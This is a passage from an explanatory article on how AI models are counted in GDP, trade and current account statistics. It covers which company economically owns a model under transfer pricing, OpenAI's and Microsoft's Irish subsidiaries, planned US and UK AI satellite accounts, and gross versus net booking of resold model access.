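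Inconsistencies also appear in world totals. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so all current account balances should add up to zero. In 2024 they added up to almost $500 billion, according to *Large Current Account Discrepancies are Persistent at the Global Level* (Gavrilovic, Gweder and colleagues, 2025). Most of the excess came from services and a smaller part from goods. An opposite error in primary income, which includes dividends, offset some of it.

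Mixing the two rules can produce errors in services and income with these signs. In the example where C bills directly, the three countries together record 200 of services exports and 160 of imports, an excess of 40. B records dividends of 40 paid to C, which C never records as received. The two errors cancel, so mixed rules cannot explain why the total is $500 billion rather than zero. If B followed the payment rule and C the location rule, both signs would be reversed.

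If A's survey missed the customer's purchase of 100 while every other country recorded its part of the sale, A's deficit would look 100 smaller than it is, and recorded balances would show the world with a surplus of 100 with itself. Recording the sale under the wrong partner would leave A's balance correct. Omissions therefore matter for the IMF's *2026 External Sector Report* (2026), in which staff judge whether the current account balances of 30 large economies are excessive.

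## Finding which country owns the model inside a multinational group

In the four-country sale, headquarters in C keeps 40 of the customer's 100 after paying for computing. A multinational can move most of that 40 to another country by changing which of its companies owns the rights to the model, without moving any researchers or chips. GDP then rises in one country and falls in the other, so statisticians need a rule for deciding which company owns the model.

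### Why the owner gets most of the value

Transfer prices are the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Most countries' tax laws require them to match what unrelated companies would have agreed. This test is manageable for routine work, such as renting out servers or running sales offices, because many independent firms do the same work and tax inspectors can check what they earn. A lab's best model has no close substitute, and the lab rarely sells the rights to it, so there is no market price to use for comparison.

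Groups usually avoid this problem by first setting the pay of the companies that do routine work. In a cost-plus arrangement, such a company receives its costs plus a small margin. A sales office with costs of 10 and a margin of 10% receives 11, whether its customers spend 50 or 500. The model's owner receives the rest of the customers' money, which can leave it with most of the group's profit if the model sells well and a loss if it doesn't.

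Legal title alone does not entitle a company to all the remaining profit. Under the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines, the group must also reward the companies that develop, improve, maintain, protect and exploit the asset, and those that control the risks. A shell company's claim to the profit is therefore hard to defend, while a subsidiary that paid for the rights and employs managers who can make decisions about them has a much better claim.

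### How statisticians choose the owner

As with a dedicated server, statisticians look for the model's economic owner, the unit that bears the risks and takes the rewards. They ask which company loses money if a training run fails and which one profits if customers like the model.

Because of the residence rule, compilers cannot treat the group as one business and place the model wherever the researchers work. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts calls economic ownership the main difficulty with intellectual property inside cloud groups, and refers compilers to the chapters on globalisation in BPM7 and the 2025 SNA. It suggests licensing contracts, company accounts, regulatory filings and tax documents as evidence of ownership.

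Suppose researchers in C spend 500 training a model. If headquarters in C pays for the work and keeps the rights, headquarters owns the model. Suppose instead that a subsidiary in D commissions the work, pays headquarters 550 and agrees to bear the loss if the model fails. In that case the subsidiary owns the model from the start, and C has exported 550 of research services to D.

The same managers control both companies in that contract, decide how much D pays, and can rewrite the terms. The subsidiary's risk is therefore partly nominal, and a compiler who follows the contract may record an owner that the group chose for tax reasons. But a compiler who ignores the contract might name a different owner from the one the other country's compilers chose.

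Some transfers leave no paperwork. The Working Group gives the example of software updates that headquarters develops and sends to data centres around the world without a separate charge. A lab can copy a trained model to a foreign server in the same way. Copying the model does not change its owner, because the same company still bears the risk, but trade statistics may include no payment for an input the data centre needs to operate.

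### One sale under three arrangements

Suppose again that a customer in A pays 100 and the data centre in B receives 60. Headquarters in C owns the subsidiary in D, which spends 10 on sales staff. That leaves a profit of 30. For simplicity, the example assumes that headquarters has already trained the model and has no other costs, and that compilers record payments as the companies make them.

- **D owns the rights.** It collects 100, pays the data centre 60 and its staff 10, and keeps 30.
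- **D pays royalties.** It collects 100 and pays the same costs, but also pays headquarters 28 for the right to sell the model. It keeps 2.
- **D works on a cost-plus basis.** Headquarters is the seller and pays the data centre. It pays D 11 for its sales work, so D keeps 1.

| Arrangement | Profit in C | Profit in D | Value added in C | Value added in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D owns the rights | 0 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
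| D pays royalties | 28 | 2 | 28 | 12 |
| D is paid cost-plus | 29 | 1 | 29 | 11 |

Value added in B is 60 in every case, so the total is always 100. Moving the rights from headquarters to D raises D's GDP from 11 to 40, although its sales staff do the same work for the same pay.

Royalties and cost-plus payments give similar figures here, but they divide risk differently. Suppose the royalty is 28% of sales, and the customer pays only 90 while costs stay the same. A subsidiary that pays royalties would owe 25.2 and lose 5.2. On a cost-plus basis, it would still earn 1, and headquarters' profit would fall to 19.

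The three arrangements also produce different trade figures for the same purchase by one customer. When D owns the rights, it exports 100 of services to A and imports 60 from B, so world exports are 160. When D pays royalties, it also imports 28 from C, which raises world exports to 188. Under cost-plus, D exports only 11, to headquarters, and A imports from C instead of D. World exports are then 171.

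National income barely changes across the three arrangements, because the balance of payments counts a foreign subsidiary's profit as its parent's income even when the subsidiary keeps the cash. Before tax, national income is 60 in B, 30 in C and 10 in D under all three. If D taxes profit at 15%, however, it gains 4.5 when the subsidiary owns the rights and 0.15 when the subsidiary is paid cost-plus.

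### OpenAI Ireland

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the direct provider of its services to EU users on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency, an Irish business news site. European revenue, and perhaps a large profit, might therefore appear in Dublin.

OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 suggest that its parent owns the model. The company earns revenue from its parent through a cost-plus arrangement. It acts as an agent in its contracts with customers and books revenue net, leaving out money it collects for someone else. For example, if a customer pays an agent 100 and 97 belongs to the parent, the agent's revenue is 3.

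The word "agent" is useful evidence about ownership. FRS 102, the company's accounting standard, treated a seller as an agent if it was not exposed to the significant risks and rewards of the sale. Statisticians use much the same test to identify the economic owner. The balance sheet also lists no intellectual property, only €138,646 of office improvements, fittings and equipment, a rental deposit and short-term items. This is weaker evidence because companies often leave software they developed themselves off their balance sheets.

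OpenAI Ireland had 17 employees on average, including directors. Its accumulated profit rose by about €406,000 during the year, or roughly €24,000 per employee. As a small company, it could file abridged accounts, which omit turnover, but its unpaid value added tax (VAT) gives some idea of its sales. It owed €27.0 million in VAT at the end of the year. Standard VAT rates in the EU run from 17% to 27%, so the debt implies taxed sales of roughly €100 million to €160 million. Its total sales for the year were probably higher, because it may already have paid VAT on earlier sales and business customers in other EU countries usually account for the tax themselves.

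Other group companies owed OpenAI Ireland €127.2 million, and it owed them €100.9 million. These balances would make sense if another company in the group held the customers' payments while OpenAI Ireland owed the tax on them. The accounts do not confirm this, because a subsidiary can leave out transactions with its group if the group controls all its voting rights.

The arrangement looks like the cost-plus case above, so Irish GDP should include little more than the subsidiary's wages and its small margin. The trade figures are less certain. Under the draft rule for online software and platforms, a French customer who contracts with OpenAI Ireland imports the full 100 from Ireland. If Irish compilers relied on the company's net revenue, they would record only a small export of services to the United States and no matching export to France.

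Recording the sale gross would fix the mismatch. In the example, Ireland would export 100 to France and import 89 from the United States. Its value added would be 11 either way, so for a subsidiary like this one, GDP is a much safer measure of Ireland's part in the business than exports are.

The remainder goes to a parent that loses money. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), which draws on leaked audited accounts. That is an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. A cost-plus subsidiary can still report a profit in such a year, because its parent has agreed to pay its costs plus a markup. OpenAI's value added could also be positive despite the loss, because value added is calculated before deducting wages.

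In its *UK Tax Strategy* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not engage in artificial tax arrangements or in activities "aimed solely at reducing UK tax liabilities", but it does not say which company owns the models. The Irish accounts are better evidence, though they cover only the first year of the arrangement and OpenAI could change its contracts.

### Subsidiaries of Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's British subsidiary also seems to earn a margin on its costs. It had turnover of £29.5 million and a pre-tax profit of £2.6 million in 2024, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. That is a profit of nearly 10% on costs of £26.9 million. In 2023 the margin was about 11%. A cost-plus contract would explain why the margin hardly changed while turnover rose almost sixfold, but two years of figures are too few to prove that one exists.

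The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are harder to interpret. It made a profit of £4.1 million in 2024 after a loss of £1.2 million in its first 15 months. A company whose costs are guaranteed to be covered should not normally lose money, but start-up expenses or the treatment of employee shares could have caused the loss.

Microsoft, by contrast, keeps valuable rights in Ireland. *Microsoft's Irish subsidiaries paid close to $50bn in dividends to parent* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two main businesses there. Microsoft Ireland Research licenses rights to other companies in the group, and Microsoft Ireland Operations sells products and services across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific.

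| Year to June 2025 | Microsoft Ireland Research | Microsoft Ireland Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Licenses rights | Sells to customers |
| Revenue | $76 billion | $93.1 billion |
| Profit | $36 billion after tax | $5.2 billion before tax |

Microsoft Ireland Research had 1,463 employees and made about $25 million in profit per employee. The selling company kept less than 6% of its revenue. The owner of the rights therefore had most of the profit, as in the case where D owns the model. Here, however, the owner and the seller are separate companies in Ireland, so any royalties the seller pays to Microsoft Ireland Research are domestic payments and do not appear in trade statistics.

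The company accounts do not translate directly into GDP. Microsoft Ireland Research's revenue, profit and $5.4 billion tax bill imply costs of about $35 billion, of which staff account for only $0.3 billion. Statisticians measure GDP before subtracting depreciation, so the other costs count towards it if they are mostly write-downs of rights the company bought earlier, but not if they are mostly services it bought and used up during the year. The company's value added could therefore be anywhere from about $42 billion to $76 billion.

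Microsoft Corporation received $48 billion of dividends through another Irish company in the same year, up from $23 billion the year before. The increase has little effect on national income, because the profit counts as American income when the Irish companies earn it. The dividends also include profit from Microsoft's other software and cloud services, so an analyst cannot treat them as income from AI.

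### What relocated rights did to Irish GDP

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. The increase came mainly from a few multinationals moving valuable assets to Ireland, mostly intellectual property, rather than from existing workers and factories producing more. The income from those assets became part of Irish output. Growth in aircraft leasing also contributed.

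Gross national income (GNI), the national income measure used above, did not fully solve Ireland's problem. Suppose a relocated asset earns 40 a year and depreciates by 30, leaving a net profit of 10 for a foreign parent. GDP rises by 40. GNI subtracts the parent's 10 but not the depreciation, so it still rises by 30, although nobody in Ireland is better off.

The Central Statistics Office therefore introduced modified gross national income, or GNI*, in 2017. GNI* is GNI minus depreciation on relocated intellectual property and on leased aircraft, and minus the income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland without bringing much business. In the example, GNI* does not rise. In the first published figures, GNI* for 2016 was about €190 billion, compared with GDP of about €275 billion.

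GNI* is a better guide than GDP to what Irish residents earn, but it does not correct Ireland's export figures. Intellectual property rights held in Ireland help explain why Ireland and the Netherlands had 53% of OECD computer services exports in 2016. The Working Group believes that multinationals often use intellectual property and transfer prices to place a disproportionate share of production in low-tax countries, and that this notably affects cloud computing. Ireland and the Netherlands also have real technology workforces, so tax planning does not explain all of the 53%. Labs were not yet selling API access in 2016, and a lab that pays its Irish subsidiary on a cost-plus basis would add much less to Ireland's GDP than Microsoft does.

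### Reassigning profit by formula

Some economists would ignore where a group books its profit and divide the total among countries by a formula. Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2017), in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Domestic Productivity Measurement*, did this for US multinationals using confidential survey data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They added up each group's worldwide profit and divided it among countries, giving equal weight to each country's share of the group's pay and its share of the group's sales to outside customers.

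The adjustment moved profit back to the United States. It raised measured US productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.25 points a year from 2004 to 2008, which left productivity about 2% higher by 2008. It had no effect on growth after that. In research-intensive industries, it raised value added by as much as 8% in the mid-2000s. The US productivity slowdown became milder but did not disappear.

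Suppose a lab makes a worldwide profit of 30 and rents its computing from an unrelated firm. Its subsidiary in D owns the model, books all the sales and has 10% of the group's pay. Headquarters in C has the other 90% of pay. The formula averages D's shares of sales (100%) and pay (10%) to get 55%, so D gets 16.5 and C gets 13.5. Under the company accounts, D would get all 30.

Pay is a reasonable clue to where a lab's researchers work. Sales are a worse one, because a country does not produce a model by buying answers from it. Using sales also brings back the billing problem. If headquarters booked the sales in this example, D's share would fall to 5% and its profit to 1.5, even though nobody's job had changed. Compilers could count sales by the customer's country instead, but half the profit might then be assigned to countries where the lab has no staff or equipment.

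The formula also leaves out capital, which is a serious gap for AI because a data centre full of expensive chips may employ few people. If a lab owned one in B, the formula would give B very little profit unless the centre also sold to outsiders. And this year's pay may not reflect where the work that built the model was done, especially if the lab has since moved its research team.

The formula also causes difficulty when a group makes a loss. Suppose a subsidiary of OpenAI had 20% of the group's outside sales and 1% of its payroll. The formula would assign it 10.5% of the 2025 operating loss, or about $2.2 billion, even if its contract guaranteed it a small profit. That would be an odd measure of what the subsidiary produced, though it might be a fair way to share the cost of a global business.

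International statistical rules allow formulas in a narrow case. When a business operates as one unit across several countries and compilers cannot identify a parent or separate branches, the Working Group tells them to divide its operations by equity shares, equally, or by a measure such as wages or tonnage. An undersea cable operator might qualify, but a lab with a US parent and an Irish subsidiary would not, because they are separate companies with their own accounts.

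Reassigned profits are still useful for checking official figures, particularly when a subsidiary's profit is far out of proportion to its staff. But a country should not use them to adjust its GDP unless the other countries involved do the same. If the United States added 13.5 to its output and Ireland subtracted nothing, the world total would be 13.5 too high.

### US tax changes and the location of rights

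American tax law now gives labs good reasons to keep ownership of their models in the United States. Since 2018 the country has taxed some of the income that companies earn from foreign customers at a reduced rate. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, raised that rate from about 13.1% to about 14% for tax years that begin in 2026 or later, instead of letting it rise to 16.4% as scheduled. The act also removed a rule that reduced the benefit for companies with many buildings and machines, which matters to any lab that builds its own data centres.

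The act lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, but they must spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. This mainly favours American researchers over foreign ones, though it also makes it simpler to keep the research and the rights in one country.

Ireland has become less attractive. Its corporate tax rate is 12.5%, but large multinationals now pay at least 15% under the global minimum tax, and O'Brien reports that this higher rate applies to Microsoft Ireland Research. An agreement in January 2026 exempted groups with US parents from parts of the minimum tax, but Ireland can still collect its own top-up to 15%. Before state taxes, a profitable lab that sells abroad could therefore pay slightly less tax on rights held in the United States than on the same rights held in Ireland.

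These rates affect a loss-making lab's future profits more than its current tax bills, because the reduced US rate works through a deduction from taxable profit. Keeping the rights in the United States also keeps the early losses there, where the lab can usually deduct them from later profits.

Companies that already hold rights in Ireland could owe Irish tax on the rights' increase in value if they move them. Microsoft paid $6.5 billion of tax on $50.5 billion of Irish profit in the year to June 2026, compared with $6.25 billion of US federal tax, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft paid more tax to Ireland than Washington last year* (2026). These figures predate the new US rate, which first applies to Microsoft in the financial year that began in July 2026.

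## Recording the model and its sales in GDP

Once statisticians know which country owns a model, they record both the owner's sales of the model's answers and its spending on building the next model in that country's accounts. They count this spending as investment, so it can raise the country's GDP before any customer has paid for the new model's answers.

### Sales in the selling country

Statisticians can also measure GDP from expenditure. They add up what households, governments, investors and foreign buyers spend on finished goods and services, then subtract imports. The result should equal the sum of value added.

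Carpinelli and colleagues traced computing and AI services through the expenditure side of the US accounts. The table follows their mapping.

| Buyer | Entry in US GDP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Household consumption | A person subscribes to ChatGPT |
| Government | Government consumption | The Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud |
| Company doing research | Investment in intellectual property | OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud |
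| Foreign customer | Exports of computer services | A foreign firm uses Google's cloud in a US data centre |
| Domestic company in its ordinary business | None, because the service is intermediate consumption | A car maker uses AI on its production line |

Suppose a US lab and its US suppliers produce model access worth 100. The lab sells 40 abroad, 20 to households, 5 to the government and 35 to US companies for their everyday work. If no buyer cuts other spending, the sales abroad, to households and to the government add 65 directly to final expenditure. The other 35 is a cost to the companies that bought it. If their own sales stay the same, their value added falls by 35, so GDP rises by 65 rather than 100. If the AI helps them sell 35 more of their own products, GDP rises by the full 100.

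In 2025, Goldman Sachs economists pointed out that AI a company buys as an input counts towards final demand only when someone buys the finished product, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*. This does not by itself make GDP too low, because the input's cost is already part of the finished product's price, and statisticians should count a half-finished product as work in progress, which is a form of investment.

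No statistics divide AI output between final buyers and companies that use it as an input. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final buyers take a large share because companies outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt it. That assumption is more plausible for chatbot subscriptions and for the computing that labs use in training than for API sales, which go mostly to businesses. Businesses' API purchases enter final expenditure directly only if the customer is abroad or uses the model for research.

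The assumption affects the authors' estimate of how much new data centres could add to GDP. They estimate that installing a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of land, buildings and cooling. At published prices, a similar rack rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. They conclude that the annual revenue of new AI data centres is of the same order as the investment in them, and that GDP could soon rise by a comparable amount. The estimate depends on the racks being fully rented at list prices, but large customers negotiate their own prices.

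Official figures are too broad to test the estimate. US exports of computer services reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier, but that total includes all kinds of software and cloud computing.

On the production side, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Their share of the industry's value added is probably smaller, because gross output includes the value of the computing they buy to produce answers.

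### Purchases in the buying country

A household that pays 20 a month for a foreign chatbot adds 20 to its country's consumption and 20 to its imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Foreign API access is a cost to a company, so the company's value added rises only if it sells more or spends less on other inputs. The effect on the country's GDP can be quite different from the effect on the company.

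Suppose a company sells 200 of services to households and buys 50 of translation from a local agency that buys no inputs. The company's value added is 150 and the agency's is 50, so together they contribute 200 to GDP. The company then replaces the agency with a foreign lab's API, which costs 10, and keeps its own sales and prices the same.

The company's value added rises from 150 to 190, and its profit rises by 40. The agency's value added falls from 50 to zero. GDP therefore falls from 200 to 190. The expenditure approach also gives 190, since households still spend 200 but 10 of imports is now subtracted.

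Other versions of the switch give different results.

| What the company does | GDP before | GDP after |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 50 of domestic services with 10 of foreign API access | 200 | 190 |
| Replaces 50 of domestic services with 10 of API access from a domestic lab | 200 | 200 |
| Replaces 50 of foreign services with 10 of foreign API access | 150 | 190 |
| Keeps the domestic services and buys 10 of foreign API access as well | 200 | 190 |

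In the first round, GDP is 190 whether the company keeps or drops the translation agency, because only the import changes the total. But dropping the agency frees the translators to do other work. If they produce 10 of something else, GDP returns to 200, and if their new work is as valuable as their old jobs, it reaches 240. The gain from imported AI therefore depends largely on how quickly displaced workers find other work, which the first-round figures don't measure.

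The company may also pass its savings on to customers. If it cuts its prices by 40, households pay 160 for the same services, and GDP in current prices falls to 150 until they spend the 40 on something else. Households have lost nothing, so comparisons over time need figures adjusted for price changes.

### Training as own-account investment

A trained model can produce answers for months or years, so it is more like a machine than a batch of raw materials. When a lab builds a model for its own use, there is no sale price to record. National accountants therefore treat the lab as if it had sold the model to itself, usually at the total cost of making it. They add this amount to both the lab's output and its investment.

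Suppose a lab spends 100 on training, paying 40 to its staff and 60 to a domestic cloud company that buys no inputs. The lab's output rises by 100 and its intermediate consumption by the 60 it paid for computing, so its value added rises by 40. The cloud company's value added rises by 60, so GDP rises by 100.

If the lab rents the computing abroad, investment is still 100 but imports are 60, so GDP in the lab's country rises by only 40. GDP in the country with the data centre rises by 60. The lab's country still records the whole model, worth 100, as its asset. A country can therefore own a large stock of AI models even though much of the work to produce them was done abroad.

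The result changes again if a foreign subsidiary commissions the model and owns it from the start. The lab's country then exports research services and does not record the model as an asset. The subsidiary's country imports and invests the same amount, so its GDP does not change in the year of training. It later receives the profits from selling answers.

Compilers need complete cost data. If the lab reported its researchers' pay as research spending but left out the 60 of domestic computing, compilers would record investment of 40 instead of 100. The lab's value added would be minus 20, and GDP would rise by 40. If the computing were foreign, GDP would appear to fall by 20 because the lab had trained a model.

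Valuing a model at cost also means that its quality does not affect measured investment. If a lab spends the same amount on two models, they count as equal investments when they are built, even if one goes on to attract millions of customers and the other disappoints. The successful model adds more to GDP later, through its sales. A fall in the cost of training would reduce measured investment in current prices even if the models got better.

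Models lose value as better ones replace them. GDP doesn't subtract this loss, but net domestic product does. A model that cost 100 reduces net domestic product by 50 a year if it loses its value evenly over two years, or by 20 a year if it does so over five. Carpinelli and colleagues make a similar point about chips, which owners may have to replace frequently. They expect data centres to have a much smaller effect on net income than on gross income over the long run.

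A fixed asset must normally be useful in production for more than a year, so a model that a lab withdraws after nine months could fail to qualify. But its training may produce methods and code that the lab uses in later models, and these would still qualify as research and development (R&D) or software. This is a good reason to count most training as investment even when individual models are short-lived.

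### OpenAI's value added in 2025

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 allow a rough calculation. TechSpot, a technology news site, published a breakdown from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Revenue was $13.07 billion and the operating loss was $20.92 billion, so operating costs totaled $33.99 billion. R&D cost $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The cost of revenue, which is probably mostly the cost of running the models for users, was $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, which leaves $1.58 billion for everything else.

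Value added is calculated by subtracting what OpenAI bought from other companies, but not its staff pay or depreciation. The breakdown does not give pay or depreciation, so the table assumes what share of each item was purchases. It counts all payments to Microsoft as purchases. The shares for the other items are guesses, deliberately set far apart.

| Cost in 2025 | Amount, $ billion | Pay and depreciation, low case | Pay and depreciation, high case |
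|---|---|---|---|
| R&D paid to Microsoft | 10.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Other R&D | 8.59 | 3.44 (40%) | 6.87 (80%) |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 0 | 0.75 (10%) |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.57 (10%) | 1.72 (30%) |
| Other costs | 1.58 | 0.47 (30%) | 0.95 (60%) |
| **Total** | **33.99** | **4.48** | **10.29** |

OpenAI's purchases from other companies were therefore $29.51 billion in the low case and $23.70 billion in the high case. If all its R&D counts as investment, its output is revenue of $13.07 billion plus $19.18 billion of R&D, or $32.25 billion. Value added is then:

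- **Low case:** 32.25 − 29.51 = $2.7 billion
- **High case:** 32.25 − 23.70 = $8.6 billion

Value added can be positive despite the large loss mainly because company accounts and national accounts treat R&D differently. OpenAI's accounts show $19.18 billion of R&D as an expense for the year. The national accounts also count that amount as output, which reduces the apparent shortfall from $20.92 billion to $1.74 billion. Value added does not subtract pay or depreciation, so it is positive if together they exceed $1.74 billion.

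The result is much more sensitive to the treatment of R&D than to the guesses about pay. If only half of the R&D counts as investment, value added is minus $6.9 billion in the low case and minus $1.0 billion in the high case. Value added is positive only if at least 86% of the R&D counts in the low case and 55% in the high case. If none of it counted, pay and depreciation would have to exceed $20.92 billion for value added to be positive.

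Depreciation of earlier models would lower the net figure. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024. If this spending produced assets that lost their value evenly over two years, starting in 2025, depreciation in 2025 was $3.9 billion. Subtracting it gives a range of minus $1.2 billion to $4.6 billion, not counting depreciation of equipment or older models.

The calculation covers OpenAI's whole group, so a small part of the value added belongs to countries such as Ireland and Britain. It leaves out the value added of Microsoft and other suppliers, which provided much of OpenAI's $24 billion to $30 billion in purchases. A positive figure does not mean that the models are worth what they cost, because statisticians would record the same investment in the year of training even if the models later failed to find customers.

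### The US account of AI production

The Bureau of Economic Analysis has been working on a way to separate AI from the rest of US output. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) explains the approach with supply and use tables, which show the industries and imports that supply each product and the industries and final buyers that use it.

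In one of their examples, a telephone company pays a software developer $100 for an AI customer service application. The developer buys $20 of inputs, so its value added is $80 and its suppliers' is $20. The purchase counts as $100 of investment in software. In another example, the telephone company builds the application itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming. Nobody pays for the finished application, but the company's investment and value added are both $100.

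In their last example, a developer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a client $100 of custom software. The generator's owner has value added of $25 and the developer has $75. If the generator's owner were abroad, US value added would be $75. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 as the full value of AI in the finished software, because the generator may also have saved the developer time, and that gain would be part of the developer's profit.

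GDP is $100 in all three of these domestic examples, but the Bureau's tables do not show AI separately in any of them. The tables have no category solely for AI, although they are detailed enough to have three for woodworking circular saw blades. Highfill and colleagues therefore propose a satellite account, a set of statistics that regroups parts of GDP around a theme. The Bureau already has satellite accounts for the marine economy, which it put at 1.8% of GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which it put at 10.0%.

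To build one for AI, compilers would choose the relevant product categories, estimate AI's share of each, and use the supply and use tables to work out value added, jobs and pay. Suppose software publishers produce 500, a tenth of it is AI, and value added is 60% of the industry's output. The simplest method would give AI output of 50 and value added of 30.

The 60% ratio could be badly wrong for a lab. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so value added from its sales alone would be less than 45% of revenue if all that computing served customers. The ratio would change if some of the computing trained new models and national accountants counted that part as investment. A reliable estimate would need cost figures from the labs.

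Estimating the AI share of each category is also difficult. Highfill and colleagues consider several sources:

- **Market research firms** sell figures on AI revenue, but these can be expensive.
- **Company filings** cover the largest producers, but may not separate US production from foreign production.
- **Employment figures** show how many data scientists and similar specialists an industry has, though much of their work is not AI. They may be most useful as a ceiling.
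- **Surveys of R&D** have asked about AI, and 2,590 US companies reported spending on it in 2019. The surveys have not repeated the questions consistently.

The paper does not estimate total AI production. Arora (2026), the Bureau's director, promised experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy by the end of 2026. The work covers data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Highfill and colleagues had left open whether data centre construction belonged in such an account. If the Bureau includes construction, the total could fall when building slows, even while sales of AI services keep growing.

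In an outside estimate, Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* put US "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). OpenAI's revenue that year was only about 5% of this, so the estimate probably includes much more than sales of model access. Korinek and McKelvey describe the estimate as preliminary and also call for a satellite account.

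The Bureau's other research on AI concerns its use. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* summarises work by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels that compared AI-intensive industries with others, starting from 2022. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in the AI-intensive group, according to the website New Space Economy, but the result was weaker when they chose the industries by their AI use in 2018. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) also linked AI use to lower output prices and lower labour and materials costs. These findings are associations between industries and cannot measure how much AI the country produces.

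### The UK account and the data centre problem

The UK is at an earlier stage. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out a plan for an account consistent with the national accounts. The ONS has chosen several product categories relevant to AI. It says a lack of detail in existing statistics makes it hard to isolate AI's effect, and lists residence and economic ownership among the problems it has to resolve.

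These problems are likely to be serious for Britain because it has AI researchers, data centres and customers, but foreign companies often own the models. If a British subsidiary helps to develop a model on a cost-plus basis for a US parent that bears the risk, Britain exports research services and the model is an American asset. Statisticians who counted only British investment in AI models would miss this work. If they counted every model that people in Britain had helped to build, they would record American assets as British.

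The contribution of British data centres to GDP will depend on whether the ONS follows the location rule or the payment rule. In the four-country sale, the two rules give results for country B that differ by 40. When a British company buys API access from an Irish subsidiary, Britain records an import and no AI production. The account would be more useful if it showed imports of AI services next to domestic production.

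An ONS article from August 2026 explains how data centres enter the UK accounts. The building, servers and software, including AI models, count as investment. Once the centre is running, sales of hosting and cloud computing add to output. Electricity and cooling water are intermediate consumption, while staff pay and operating profits are part of value added. The ONS does not yet count data as an asset, though it will have to under the 2025 SNA.

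The article also differs slightly from the draft guidance on cloud computing, because the ONS counts a software licence as investment only if it lasts more than a year. The insurer's twelve-month licence would therefore be an intermediate cost in Britain.

The ONS cannot identify total investment in data centres or their total output because it classifies each reporting unit, which may cover several sites, by its dominant activity. If a property company builds a data centre for 100 and a cloud company fills it with servers worth 300, the ONS records the 100 as investment by the real estate industry and the 300 as investment by the cloud company's industry. If the cloud company leases the servers instead, they count as its investment only under a financial lease.

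A new British industrial classification will not solve this, because the ONS will still classify each unit by its dominant activity. It also does not expect to use the new classification in the national accounts before 2031. Import figures do not help much either, because they show how many computers arrived but not how many went to data centres.

The ONS estimates that investment in digital infrastructure came to £11.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*. The estimate is experimental and excludes data centres owned by property companies, as well as cooling systems, power equipment and server racks. Digital infrastructure also has many uses besides AI, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Britain invests in AI.

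## Following AI through resellers and into other companies' products

The United States and Britain are preparing accounts of AI production that would count what labs and their suppliers make. Much of that output reaches its final buyer through cloud companies that resell models or software firms that build them into their own products. Resale can make AI revenue look too large, since two companies may report the same sale. AI is hard to see when it is built into another product, because the buyer's invoice lists only hospital software or an accountant's fee.

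### One resale booked four ways

Suppose a customer pays 100 for a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps 20 and passes on 80. A company that books the sale gross reports all 100 as revenue and the other company's share as a cost. A company that books it net, as OpenAI's Irish subsidiary does, reports only its own share as revenue.

Whether a company books gross or net depends on whether it is the principal or the agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the principal is the company that controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. If both companies apply this test the same way, one books gross and the other net. But each company makes its own judgement, so four combinations are possible.

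| Who books the full price | Lab's revenue | Cloud company's revenue | Combined revenue | Combined value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lab | 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| Only the cloud company | 80 | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Neither | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

If neither company buys anything else, value added is 80 at the lab and 20 at the cloud company in every row. Booking gross adds the same amount to a company's revenue and its costs, so its value added doesn't change. But a lab that rewrote its contracts to become the principal would raise its revenue by 25%, from 80 to 100, without selling more tokens.

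Compilers need the lab's costs as well as its revenue to calculate value added correctly. If they assume that value added is 60% of revenue, as in the simplest version of the US method, they get 60 for a lab that books revenue gross and 48 for one that books it net, both well below the correct figure of 80.

Trade figures also depend on which company is the principal. Suppose the lab is American, the cloud company sells through an Irish subsidiary and the customer is French. If the subsidiary is the principal, France imports 100 from Ireland and Ireland imports 80 from the United States, so world exports are 180. If the lab is the principal, France imports 100 from the United States and the United States imports 20 of selling services from Ireland, so world exports are 120. In both cases, value added is 80 in the United States and 20 in Ireland.

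If the lab also spends 30 of its 80 on computing rented from the cloud company, value added is 50 at each company. The lab may still report revenue of 100, in which case a ranking by revenue would greatly overstate its part in the sale.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner sales

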